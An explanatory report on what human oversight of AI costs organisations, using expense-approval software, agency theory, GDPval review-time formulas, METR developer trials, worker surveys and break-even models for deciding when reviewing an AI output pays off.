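# What it costs to oversee AI at work, and how organisations weigh it against the time saved

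## What overseeing AI costs, and what it is weighed against

Human oversight of an AI system means people watching what the system does, checking its work, stepping in, or overruling it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it similarly. Oversight largely takes working hours, which organisations usually bought the AI system to save. Time spent checking therefore reduces the benefit, but skipping a check leaves some chance that a mistake goes through. The problem is older than AI. Employers have always had to decide how closely to supervise their staff, and auditors how many invoices to check.

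### An expense claim, from submission to payment

Expense claims illustrate the parts of this trade-off well because they are numerous, dull and mostly within the rules. Ramp, an American company that sells company cards and expense software, offers an AI reviewer called Policy Agent. Its *Policy Agent Overview* describes how the reviewer works.

Before any claim arrives, someone in finance uploads the firm's expense policy, the software turns it into a structured document, and an administrator decides which claims the system may approve alone. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* advises customers to run a test first, in which every claim still goes to a human reviewer and administrators compare the system's assessments with the reviewers' decisions.

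Then an employee takes a client to dinner and submits the receipt with a note of who was there. The software reads the receipt, collects the merchant, the amount, the employee's department and any trip details, and looks up the passages of the policy that apply. It labels the claim "approval recommended", "requires review" or "rejection recommended". It uses "requires review" when the policy is vague or information is missing.

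The administrator's rules determine what happens next. A firm might let the system approve any claim under $1,000 that is clearly within policy, or only claims from certain departments or merchants. The other claims go to a manager, who sees the system's reasoning and the policy text behind it. The manager can approve the claim, reject it, ask for changes or overrule the recommendation. If the employee paid for the dinner, the firm reimburses them after approval. If the employee used a company card, the firm has already paid, and a manager who objects can only ask for the money back.

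After payment, somebody still has to read the system's log of each recommendation and override, and the dashboard that shows how often reviewers agree with the software.

Ramp claims that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% while keeping accuracy above 99%. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that the system handles more than 65% of approvals at Ramp entirely by itself. Both are a vendor's figures about its own product, and Ramp gives neither a sample size nor a definition of accuracy. Its engineers warn that finance teams are lenient and approve reasonable claims that fall outside the policy, so agreement with the reviewers is a poor test of whether the software was right. They therefore built separate test sets with answers that their own team had checked.

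### Four kinds of cost, and the time they come out of

Oversight cost is everything an organisation spends on checking and correcting an AI system's work. Its four parts scale differently with the number of cases.

Review labour is the time people spend checking and correcting outputs. Under case-by-case review, a person checks every output before it takes effect, so twice as many outputs take twice as many hours. Escalation is when the AI system passes a case to a person for a decision. Its cost depends on the number of cases and the escalation rate, which is the share of cases the system passes on. A firm can lower that rate by rewriting a vague policy, so its escalation cost may fall even as its caseload grows.

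Monitoring combines software, often another AI model, that inspects outputs or actions and flags some of them, with people who deal with the flags. The cost of running the software rises with the caseload and the human work rises with the number of flags, while the setup cost depends on neither. The remaining cost of oversight is fixed governance, which covers writing the policy, testing the system, training reviewers, commissioning audits and keeping the documents in order. A policy costs as much to write for a hundred claims as for a hundred thousand, though the firm pays again whenever the policy or the model changes.

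EY's *What is the true cost of an AI agent?* (2026), an explainer from the accounting and consulting firm, divides costs differently, into seven categories: consumption (the charges for using the model), platform, infrastructure, governance, workforce, failure and recovery, and compliance. EY puts human review under governance, with security and guardrails, and warns that governance costs compound as agents scale while subscriptions and licences stay largely fixed, but it gives no figures. To weigh oversight against time saved, organisations need to count review hours separately, because they vary with the caseload and most other governance costs do not.

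Organisations weigh oversight against the time AI saves. Gross time saved is the human time a task took before AI minus the human time spent producing the output with AI, excluding any checking. Net time saved is gross time saved minus the added time for review, correction and escalation. The distinction is slightly awkward for expense approval, because the task is itself a check. In that case, the task is judging the claim, which the manager used to do, and the oversight is reviewing the software's judgement.

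Suppose a firm handles 1,000 claims a month, and a manager used to spend three minutes on each, or 50 hours in all. An AI system now judges every claim, so the gross saving is 50 hours. It passes 150 claims to people, in line with Ramp's 85%. These are the claims with missing receipts or ambiguous rules. If each takes ten minutes rather than three, reviewing them takes 25 hours instead of 7.5. A spot check of 40 approved claims adds another two hours. The net saving is then 23 hours, less than half the gross figure, even though the number of manual reviews fell by roughly four-fifths.

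Net time saved doesn't account for the money spent on monitoring software, audits and policy work, or for the cost of escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that take effect because nobody caught them. To know whether the system pays for itself, a firm has to compare all these costs with the value of the 23 hours saved.

### From approving every action to full delegation

An organisation can have people check an AI's work at several points, and its choice determines both what oversight costs and how much harm a mistake can do before anyone finds it.

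| Arrangement | What people do | How far a mistake can get | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Check every case before the output takes effect | Through, if the reviewer misses it | Number of cases |
| Review afterwards | Check cases after the output has taken effect | Into effect until the review, and for good if nobody can undo it | Number of cases, plus the cost of undoing mistakes |
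| Review of a sample | Check some cases, chosen by risk, by rule or at random | Through, in any case outside the sample | Size of the sample |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Watch the system, or wait for alerts, and stop it when something looks wrong | Into effect until someone notices | Number of alerts and hours of watching |
| Full delegation | Check no individual cases | Through, every time | Losses from mistakes, plus fixed governance |

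Real systems mix these. Ramp's engineers describe an "autonomy slider" that customers set. At the cautious end, a person reviews every expense above $50. This is already selective review, since smaller claims pass without human review. At the trusting end, a person sees only the claims that the software flags as suspect, and Ramp often uses this setting for its own staff. At both ends, fixed rules also limit spending and block certain vendors and categories.

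Unlike the cautious setting, the trusting one relies on the software to flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, so no person sees a misreading that it reports with confidence. The engineers use the three labels because they distrust the numerical confidence scores that language models produce, which in their experience almost always come out at 70–80%. The labels make the output easier to act on, but the trusting setting still relies on the software to flag its own likely errors.

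### The lowest total cost

Governments faced this choice with paperwork. The US government's rules require officials to examine payment vouchers before paying them, but the law lets agencies examine a statistical sample instead when they decide that this saves money. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), a letter from the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the test. An agency compares the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining a sample plus the projected losses from errors in the unexamined vouchers. If the second total is smaller, the agency can use a sample.

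The letter also shows how hard the second sum is to work out. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the Pentagon's contractors, handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. It was allowed to sample only vouchers of up to $2,500, and about 55,000 were above that. Its independent review team was examining about 1,500 of these a month. The agency asked to raise the ceiling to $500,000 for certain vouchers and projected savings of $4.2 million a year. GAO refused. The team had found errors in 13.4% of the vouchers it examined, but the agency could not show how it had picked them, so nobody could apply that rate to the rest. GAO also suspected that the agency had based the threshold on the size of the team, 6.5 full-time posts, when it should have based it on a tolerable error rate.

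GAO's test leaves out any losses under full examination, as if an examiner who opens a voucher always finds the mistake.

Economists call the costs of delegating work to someone else agency costs. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is about shareholders and managers, but it defines the agency relationship broadly, as one in which a principal engages another person, the agent, to perform a service and gives that person some authority to make decisions. (The agent in this definition is a human being, whereas today's "AI agents" are software.) Agency costs are the sum of three costs. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent spends money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that he will not harm the principal or will make good the harm if he does. Neither effort works perfectly, so some of the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal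 best, and the principal's loss from this difference is called the residual loss.

When a firm adds the cost of checking to the cost of errors, the sensible aim is the lowest total rather than the fewest errors. A firm that spends $30,000 on checking to prevent $10,000 of wrongly paid claims loses $20,000. Aiming for the lowest total normally means knowingly letting some errors through, except where the law requires a person's review whatever it costs.

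Much of this applies to AI. An expense system that approves a claim uses authority someone delegated to it, and a bad claim costs the firm the same whether a clerk or a program approved it. Jensen and Meckling also count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so Ramp's spending limits and blocked vendors count too.

Jensen and Meckling expect trouble between principal and agent because each looks after his own interests, and one of their remedies is to arrange the agent's rewards so that his interests match the principal's. This remedy does not work on an AI system, which draws no wage and does not take more care for a bonus. When it wrongly approves a dinner claim, the likely cause is a misread receipt or an unclear rule. The firm therefore has to rely on rules, monitoring and changes to the system itself. Such changes can take little work, since one clearer sentence in the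 policy can change how the system treats every later claim. One misreading can likewise be repeated across every claim of its kind.

Bonding fits AI poorly too, because software has no money with which to repay a loss. Under the voucher rules, the official who certifies an improper payment must personally repay the government, and GAO stressed that automating the process does not change that liability. The nearest substitute comes from the vendor. Ramp, for example, includes Policy Agent in its SOC 1 audit, an outside examination of the controls relevant to its customers' accounts. The vendor has interests and responds to payment, so the original theory applies to that contract unchanged. It also applies to the human reviewers. Jensen and Meckling remark that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, and a manager who approves forty claims without reading them is saving effort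 at the firm's expense.

### Systems that act in many steps

An expense reviewer makes one decision per claim, but many newer systems, called AI agents, plan a task and carry it out through a series of actions. Large companies are adopting them quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 participants that the consultancy McKinsey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

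The more steps an AI agent takes, the more there is to check. If an agent books a trip, files the expenses and emails the hotel about a refund, its final report may look fine even though one of the steps went wrong, and by then the email has been sent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch such errors by reading outputs alone. But when an agent asks for approval at every step, the material arrives faster than anyone can read it, and users who keep getting requests stop attending to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research on automation and adds no experiment.

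In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe a design in which an AI agent's action can be paused while a person reads the context and decides. A rule written in advance, a request for help from the agent, or coordinating software that detects odd behaviour or rising cost can trigger the pause. When they ran a prototype on three scenarios, a research assistant paused for review an average of 1.3 times per run, an emergency-response system 4.3 times and a supply-chain system 9.3 times. A script approved every request automatically, so the test measured how often a person would have to act, but not how long they would take or how well they would judge. If each request took two minutes, the supply-chain system would need about 19 minutes of human attention per run, and fifty runs a day would occupy two full-time reviewers.

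Users of such systems seem to give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to a summary on the community site of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from the first row of the table to the fourth, which saves them many clicks, but usage figures cannot show whether they catch as many mistakes that way.

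So far, the time people save with AI has been slow to show up in profits. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as the year before. Tinkoff and colleagues point to workflows that companies have yet to redesign. Hours lost to checking would produce the same gap, and this kind of survey can't separate the two causes. It may also underrepresent the people who do the checking, since about 72% of the respondents who described their own experience with AI at work were executives or senior managers.

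Respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and called its value significant were more likely than others to say that their organisation had worked out when a person needs to validate AI outputs. But there were only 92 such respondents, and companies that gain more from AI may simply have more staff and money to work this out.

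## How much time is left after review and correction

Checking AI output can take up most of the time AI saves, and sometimes takes longer than the time saved. How much time is left depends mainly on how often the output is usable and how long people take to determine whether it is.

### Try it, check it, redo it if it fails

Take a person who gives a task to an AI system, reads the draft that comes back, and either uses it or throws it away and does the task herself. Let H be the time the task takes her without AI, M the time the model needs to produce a draft, R the time she needs to review it, and w the share of drafts she accepts. Every task costs her M + R. The share she rejects, 1 − w, costs her H as well. Her average time per task is

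M + R + (1 − w)H

She avoids doing the full task only when the draft is good, but she reviews every draft. Without AI she would have spent H, so her average saving is wH − (M + R), which is positive only if w is greater than (M + R)/H.

She could also ask for another draft before giving up. A second attempt happens only if the first one fails, which has probability 1 − w, a third only if both fail, and so on. If she allows n attempts and then does the task herself, the average time is

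(M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ]/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

If she never gives up, this simplifies to (M + R)/w, because she needs 1/w drafts on average and each one takes M + R. Retrying saves time on average under exactly the same condition as trying once, because after rejecting a draft she faces the same choice she did at the start.

### What OpenAI measured

Both formulas come from an appendix to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers tested AI models on 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write the procedure for booking the club's guest houses.

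For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. The experts estimated that they had needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewers checked these estimates. Graders took 109 minutes to judge a model's work. The accepted share, w, is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work.

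| Model | Share preferred to the expert's work | Speed before review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The speeds are relative to an expert working without AI, so GPT-4o made experts slower. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than an expert when only the model's running time is counted, but 1.12 times faster once review and correction are included. Over 100 tasks, an expert without AI would work about 673 hours. With GPT-5, the model runs for 7.5 hours, and the expert spends 182 hours reviewing its work and 411 hours redoing the 61 tasks that failed. The total is 600 hours, a saving of 11%.

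The last column matches the case in which the expert keeps asking until a draft passes. This would be an odd way to work, because about 8% of tasks would go through five failed GPT-5 drafts, which means more than nine hours of waiting and reviewing for a task that takes the expert under seven. The formula also treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. If GPT-5 instead failed every time on the same 61% of tasks, retries would only add review time, and the best result would be the 1.12 from a single attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the formula to understate the benefit of retrying, because people improve their instructions after a failure and review faster once they know the task.

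### The 27% threshold and the ceiling

Even if the model answered instantly, by the condition above AI would save time only if experts accepted more than 109/404 of its drafts, or about 27%. o4-mini's acceptance rate was barely above that threshold. GPT-4o's was far below it, so its high speed did not help.

Even if experts accepted every draft, they would still need 109 minutes to check each one, so they could work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, derives the same ceiling, and puts it at 3.56 when GPT-5's drafting time of about 4.5 minutes is included. As long as somebody reviews every output, the 3.7 limit can rise only if review gets faster, however fast or good the model is.

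For some work, the maximum time saved is far lower. The manager in the expense example needed three minutes to judge a claim. If he checks the software's verdict by reading the receipt and policy himself, he still spends about three minutes. R is then as large as H, and even a perfect system saves him no time unless he stops checking some claims. Case-by-case review can save a lot of time only when checking the work is much quicker than doing it.

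Both numbers depend on the 404-minute figure, which is uncertain because a separate table in the same paper gives the mean time for the 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, the threshold would be 19% and the ceiling 5.2.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks grew longer. Because models fail more often on the tasks that take longest to redo, multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length understates the time needed to redo failed work. But an organisation that knows which tasks its model usually fails can avoid using it for them and save the review time.

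### Newer models

Acceptance rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. The *GDPval* slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, report that the top model matched or beat the expert in roughly 74% of comparisons. If that model drafts as fast as GPT-5, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.85 with one attempt, or 1.9 if drafting takes no time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported a rate of 84.9% for that model, which gives a speed-up of about 2.3.

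These rates count ties as successes, whereas the published calculation for GPT-5 counts only wins, so part of the improvement comes from the looser standard. The rates also come from the company that sells the model. OpenAI's later launches provide no newer rate for the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on a variant of the test as Elo scores, which rank models against one another but do not measure how many drafts an expert would accept. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include no GDPval result.

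Still, review takes up a larger share of the expert's remaining time as models improve. With GPT-5, review took about 30% of that time, and redoing failed work took most of the rest. At GPT-5.5's rate, review takes more than 60%. Since there are fewer failures left to eliminate, most further savings have to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on people who check requests for default judgments, which courts issue when one side doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages and cut review time by 24% to 34%, and accuracy also improved. If the same cut applied to GDPval's 109 minutes, the speed-up at GPT-5.5's acceptance rate would rise from 2.3 to between 2.7 and 2.9. But it is far from certain that it would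 apply, because reviewers of court papers work through a fixed list of requirements, which a slide deck or a legal memo doesn't have.

### What counts as a failed draft

The formula treats every draft that loses to the expert's work as worthless, but people often fix a weak draft instead of starting again. *Counting the Bandages* therefore varies the time a failed draft adds from zero to a full redo, and the acceptance rate from the win rate upwards. GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt then lies between 1.12 and 3.56. If fixing a draft takes half as long as doing the task, the speed-up is about 1.7. GDPval has no data on how long fixing takes, so it cannot be used to narrow the range.

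The time saved also depends on how good a draft has to be before someone will use it. In a second round of grading, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated GPT-5's version "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time, preferred it to the human's about 23% of the time, and found it acceptable but weaker about 48% of the time. Someone who would use anything that wasn't bad or catastrophic would accept about 82% of GPT-5's drafts, which would raise the formula's result from 1.12 to 2.2. On these numbers, accepting weaker but usable drafts saves about as much time as moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

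It may also let weaker work through, which the formula doesn't account for. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or almost two tasks in every hundred, as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of such mistakes. They also assume the reviewer catches every bad draft, but real reviewers miss some. The formula counts a wrong diagnosis that the reviewer misses as a success that saves 404 minutes.

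The 109 minutes stand in for a manager's review time, but they measure how long graders needed the first time they saw a task, including the time to read a stranger's instructions and files. A manager who assigned the task already knows what she asked for and might need less. But she would also have to write the instructions, and the formula leaves out that time. GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length by removing context. In an office, somebody has to supply that context, either before the first draft or after it fails.

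### Human work needs checking too

The comparison so far counts review time for AI work but not for human work, which biases it against AI. Partners review junior lawyers' memos, and most people reread a report before sending it. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time spent checking human work, although they note that such checks are common for the kind of tasks they collected.

Only the extra review time counts against the time AI saves. If a partner used to spend an hour reviewing a junior's memo and now spends an hour and a half reviewing the AI's, oversight has added half an hour. Counting the full ninety minutes would include an hour of review that the firm was already doing.

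In the formula, the time spent reviewing human work is added to H both with and without AI, because a task that a person redoes also needs its usual check. If checking a human's work also took 109 minutes, the time without AI would be 513 minutes, GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20, and the ceiling would rise from 3.56 to 4.5. At GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, the speed-up would rise from 2.3 to 2.7. These figures are an upper estimate, since the 404 minutes probably already include some of the experts' own rereading.

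The correction is modest for GPT-5 and matters more as models improve. It can also go the other way. If a firm used to send routine letters unchecked and now has someone read every AI-written one, all of that review is new work and counts against the time saved.

### Developers on the clock

Timing people with and without AI avoids most of these assumptions, because the measured time includes writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did this in the first half of 2025 with sixteen experienced software developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

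The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) recounts in an article on AI coding tools that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119, and they thought it had taken about 80. The result is out of date for current tools, but the developers' misjudgement matters for every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

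METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include zero.

METR calls these data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved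 the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably higher than its estimates.

Recording time was also a problem. Developers often work on something else while an AI agent runs, so it isn't obvious how many minutes to count towards the task. When people don't wait for the agent, M in the formula is no longer human time, and a long-running agent may take almost none of its user's time until the review starts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. That seems likely, but the trial cannot show how large the speedup is.

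### What workers report

Software vendors have surveyed thousands of people, which is cheaper than timing their work. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, reported in *Beyond Productivity* that 37% of the time AI saves goes into fixing low-quality output. Its January 2026 announcement rounded this to nearly 40% (Workday, 2026).

Workday's figure comes from an online survey of 3,200 people that Hanover Research ran in November 2025. Half were directors or above, and half were managers or below. All worked full time at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue, and all used AI at work or had personal exposure to it. They estimated how many hours a week AI saved them and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output. Workday took the midpoints of the ranges respondents ticked, added them up, and divided the hours lost by the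 hours saved.

The question about lost time concerned AI output that respondents had received from others. A colleague who saves an hour by sending round a sloppy AI-written deck may take an hour from each of three other people, and the question captures that loss. But it leaves out the time people spend repairing their own drafts, unless they had already deducted it from the hours saved. It also leaves out the time spent checking output that turned out to be fine, which is 109 minutes for every accepted draft in the GDPval calculation. The 37% measures rework, and the total time spent on review could be a good deal higher.

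The survey also doesn't show how much of the checking is new. On one page, Workday says that 77% of the group with the most rework check AI output more rigorously than human work. On another, it says that 77% check it at least as rigorously. If people check both equally, they would have spent much of that effort on human work anyway.

Glean, which sells AI search and assistants that draw on a company's own documents, published a larger survey in June 2026. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026 and covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They reported saving about 11 hours a week through AI and spending 6.4 hours on what Glean calls "botsitting". In the British edition, the figures are 12 hours saved and 6.3 lost, according to UC Today's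 *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week*.

It may be wrong to subtract the 6.4 hours from the 11, which would leave people with 4.6. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks the 6.4 hours down into 2.2 hours supervising output, 1.7 debugging, and 2.3 giving the AI the context it needs. Supplying context is part of producing the output, so it reduces the gross time saved and isn't oversight. Review and correction take 3.9 hours, or about 35% of the 11.

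It is also unclear what respondents meant by time saved. Someone who finishes a report three hours early, after all the prompting and checking, would naturally say that AI saved three hours, and subtracting the checking from that answer would count it twice. If respondents answered this way, AI saves them the full 11 hours a week. If the 11 hours are instead a gross figure, botsitting may not be the only thing to subtract. Respondents also spend 27% of their AI time, or about 4.7 hours a week, learning tools and building agents, and subtracting that as well leaves no time saved.

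Surveys like these can show that people consider checking a substantial amount of work, and who reports the most of it. Among Workday's respondents, it was concentrated among staff aged 25 to 34 and in personnel departments. The surveys can't show how long the work would have taken without AI, because nobody measured that, and the developers in METR's earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

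The vendors also have a commercial interest in how they explain the rework. Glean blames missing context, which its product supplies. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, blames outdated job descriptions and too little training. Either may be right, but both surveys compare people who differ in many other ways, and neither tested whether more context or training reduces the rework.

Self-reported review time is also a weak measure because people can reduce it by not reviewing. In Glean's survey, 69% of AI users admitted to at least one habit such as passing on work they hadn't checked or didn't understand, and 12% had sent out something they believed was wrong. Each skipped check counts as time saved, although any mistake then either takes up the recipient's time or goes unnoticed.

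## When reviewing a case is worth its cost

The calculations so far include only hours and leave out the cost of a mistake once it takes effect. To decide whether a case is worth checking, a firm needs to compare that cost with the cost of the check.

Let p be the probability that an AI output is wrong, q the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Correcting an error costs r whenever it happens. An error that escapes costs a further L, for example in refunds, complaints and lost customers. If nobody checks the output, its expected cost is p(L + r). If someone does, the firm pays for the review, for correcting the errors the reviewer catches, and for everything that follows from the errors the reviewer misses:

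c + pqr + p(1 − q)(L + r)

This is less than p(L + r) when

p × q × L > c

The correction cost r drops out because the firm pays it either way, but it still matters for measuring L. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how thoroughly to check it. In that model, correcting a detected error means redoing the whole task. If redoing the task costs nearly as much as letting the error through, L is small and catching the error is worth little.

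Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk-modelling software, points out that the usual version of the test leaves out q and compares the review cost with p × L, as if reviewers caught every error. An error that the reviewer approves costs as much as it would have without a review, and the firm has also paid for the review.

### Deming's rule for factory inspection

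If reviewers catch everything, q is 1 and the rule becomes p > c/L. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on manufacturing quality, gave factories this rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with two of his examples.

A television maker paid $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested all 60 circuits in each set and wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and fixing a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

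Deming's rule is always to inspect every part or none. If the inspector can't tell good parts from bad ones in advance, every part has the same expected loss, so inspection is worth its cost for all of them or for none. Cases handled by AI often differ in visible ways, so organisations can review only some of them.

The rule also depends on the factory testing the finished product before it leaves. That test finds every bad part, and the loss is the cost of the repair. Many AI outputs go straight to a customer, who may find an error months later or never, so L is much harder to measure.

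A reviewer can also check only part of an output. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model reviewed briefs written by AI. Its instructions stated that looking up one line took 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs (27 minutes out of 600) contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to that rate.

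But partial checks were worth more than this behaviour implies. In tests on 25 briefs with deliberate errors, one lookup caught 32% of them, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. At those rates, a single lookup is worthwhile once about 1.6% of briefs contain an error, and a full check becomes the better choice above about 5.9%. The sample is small and the reviewer was software, so the large gap between these thresholds matters more than their exact values.

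### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a firm's AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors, each uncaught error costs the firm $200, and each review costs $6. Reviewing every case costs $60,000. The reviewers catch 140 of the 200 errors, which saves $28,000, so the firm is $32,000 worse off than if it had reviewed nothing.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value | Net result if the input changes |
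|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 2% | 4.3% | −$53,000 at 0.5%; +$80,000 at 10% |
| Detection rate (q) | 70% | None | −$48,000 at 30%; −$20,000 at 100% |
| Loss per error (L) | $200 | $429 | −$57,200 at $20; +$2.74 million at $20,000 |
| Review cost (c) | $6 | $2.80 | −$172,000 at $20; +$8,000 at $2 |

Whether review is worth its cost depends most on the loss per error, because that varies widely between tasks. A wrong product description might cost $20 and a wrong contract clause $20,000, whereas error rates and review costs usually vary less. For small changes, though, the review cost matters more in this example. Cutting it by 10% saves $6,000, while raising any of the other three factors by 10% avoids only another $2,800 in losses.

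Full review would not pay for itself here even with perfect reviewers, who would avoid only $40,000 of loss. Better detection also had a modest effect in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the main American food-benefit programme. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so together they fix 64% of detectable errors. When the review relied on AI flags alone, raising the share the AI flagged from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions reaching the study's target from 17 to 21. The AI could not detect some types of error, however well it detected the others.

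A firm can sometimes reduce the cost of review by choosing a different tool. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, recommends asking vendors whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether a reviewer can trace its citations. Both affect how long a check takes, and few pilot projects report either.

### Reviewers who overturn good outputs

Reviewers also reject outputs that were right. If they wrongly overturn a share f of the good outputs, and each of these costs K in rework, delay or lost business, the value of reviewing a case becomes

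pqL − (1 − p)fK − c

With f at 5% and K at $20, reviewers in the example would overturn 490 good outputs and add $9,800 to the firm's costs.

Because there are 49 good outputs for every bad one, even a low rate of wrong rejections can cancel out the benefit of review. If both kinds of mistake cost $200, reviewers who overturn more than 1.4% of good outputs cost the firm more than they save, even if they work for free. Kovrr's conclusion that oversight adds value only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model is too strict when the two mistakes have very different costs. If an escaped error cost $10,000 and a wrong rejection $20, a reviewer who increased the overall error rate could still save the firm more than a million dollars.

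Reviewers can catch more errors by being more suspicious, but then they also reject more good work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a reviewer who sees a noisy sign of a problem and rejects the output if the sign is strong enough. In this model, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors while rejecting 5% of good outputs could catch 91% by rejecting 20%. In the example, the stricter standard would avoid another $8,300 of loss but cost $29,400 in wrong rejections.

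As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and are more likely to make a good output worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a person makes a decision with advice from AI. The person treats the advice as independent evidence even when it rests on facts she already knows, so she counts those facts twice. The paper shows theoretically that if the AI keeps improving and she gets no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the two together.

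### Rare disasters and permanent damage

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare and enormous losses. Suppose an error could cost $50 million and the same reviewers still cost $6 a case. Review is worth its cost if the error happens more than once in about 5.8 million cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, the firm would need about 17.5 million cases with no such error, which would take 146 years to collect at 10,000 cases a month. The firm will never have a long enough record, so it has to judge the risk from how the system could fail.

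A firm worth $10 million also can't average out a $50 million loss over many years, because the first one would bankrupt it. That is a good reason to spend more on review than the expected loss, as people do when they buy fire insurance. But bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose. The other $40 million falls on customers, creditors and anyone else the error hurts, so an owner who thinks only of his own money would put L at $10 million.

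Being able to undo an action affects both sides of the rule. If a firm can reverse a wrong booking the next day, L is only the cost of reversing it and the harm done in the meantime. The firm can also review the booking afterwards, so nothing has to wait. If the action deletes the only copy of a file, a later review can't prevent the loss.

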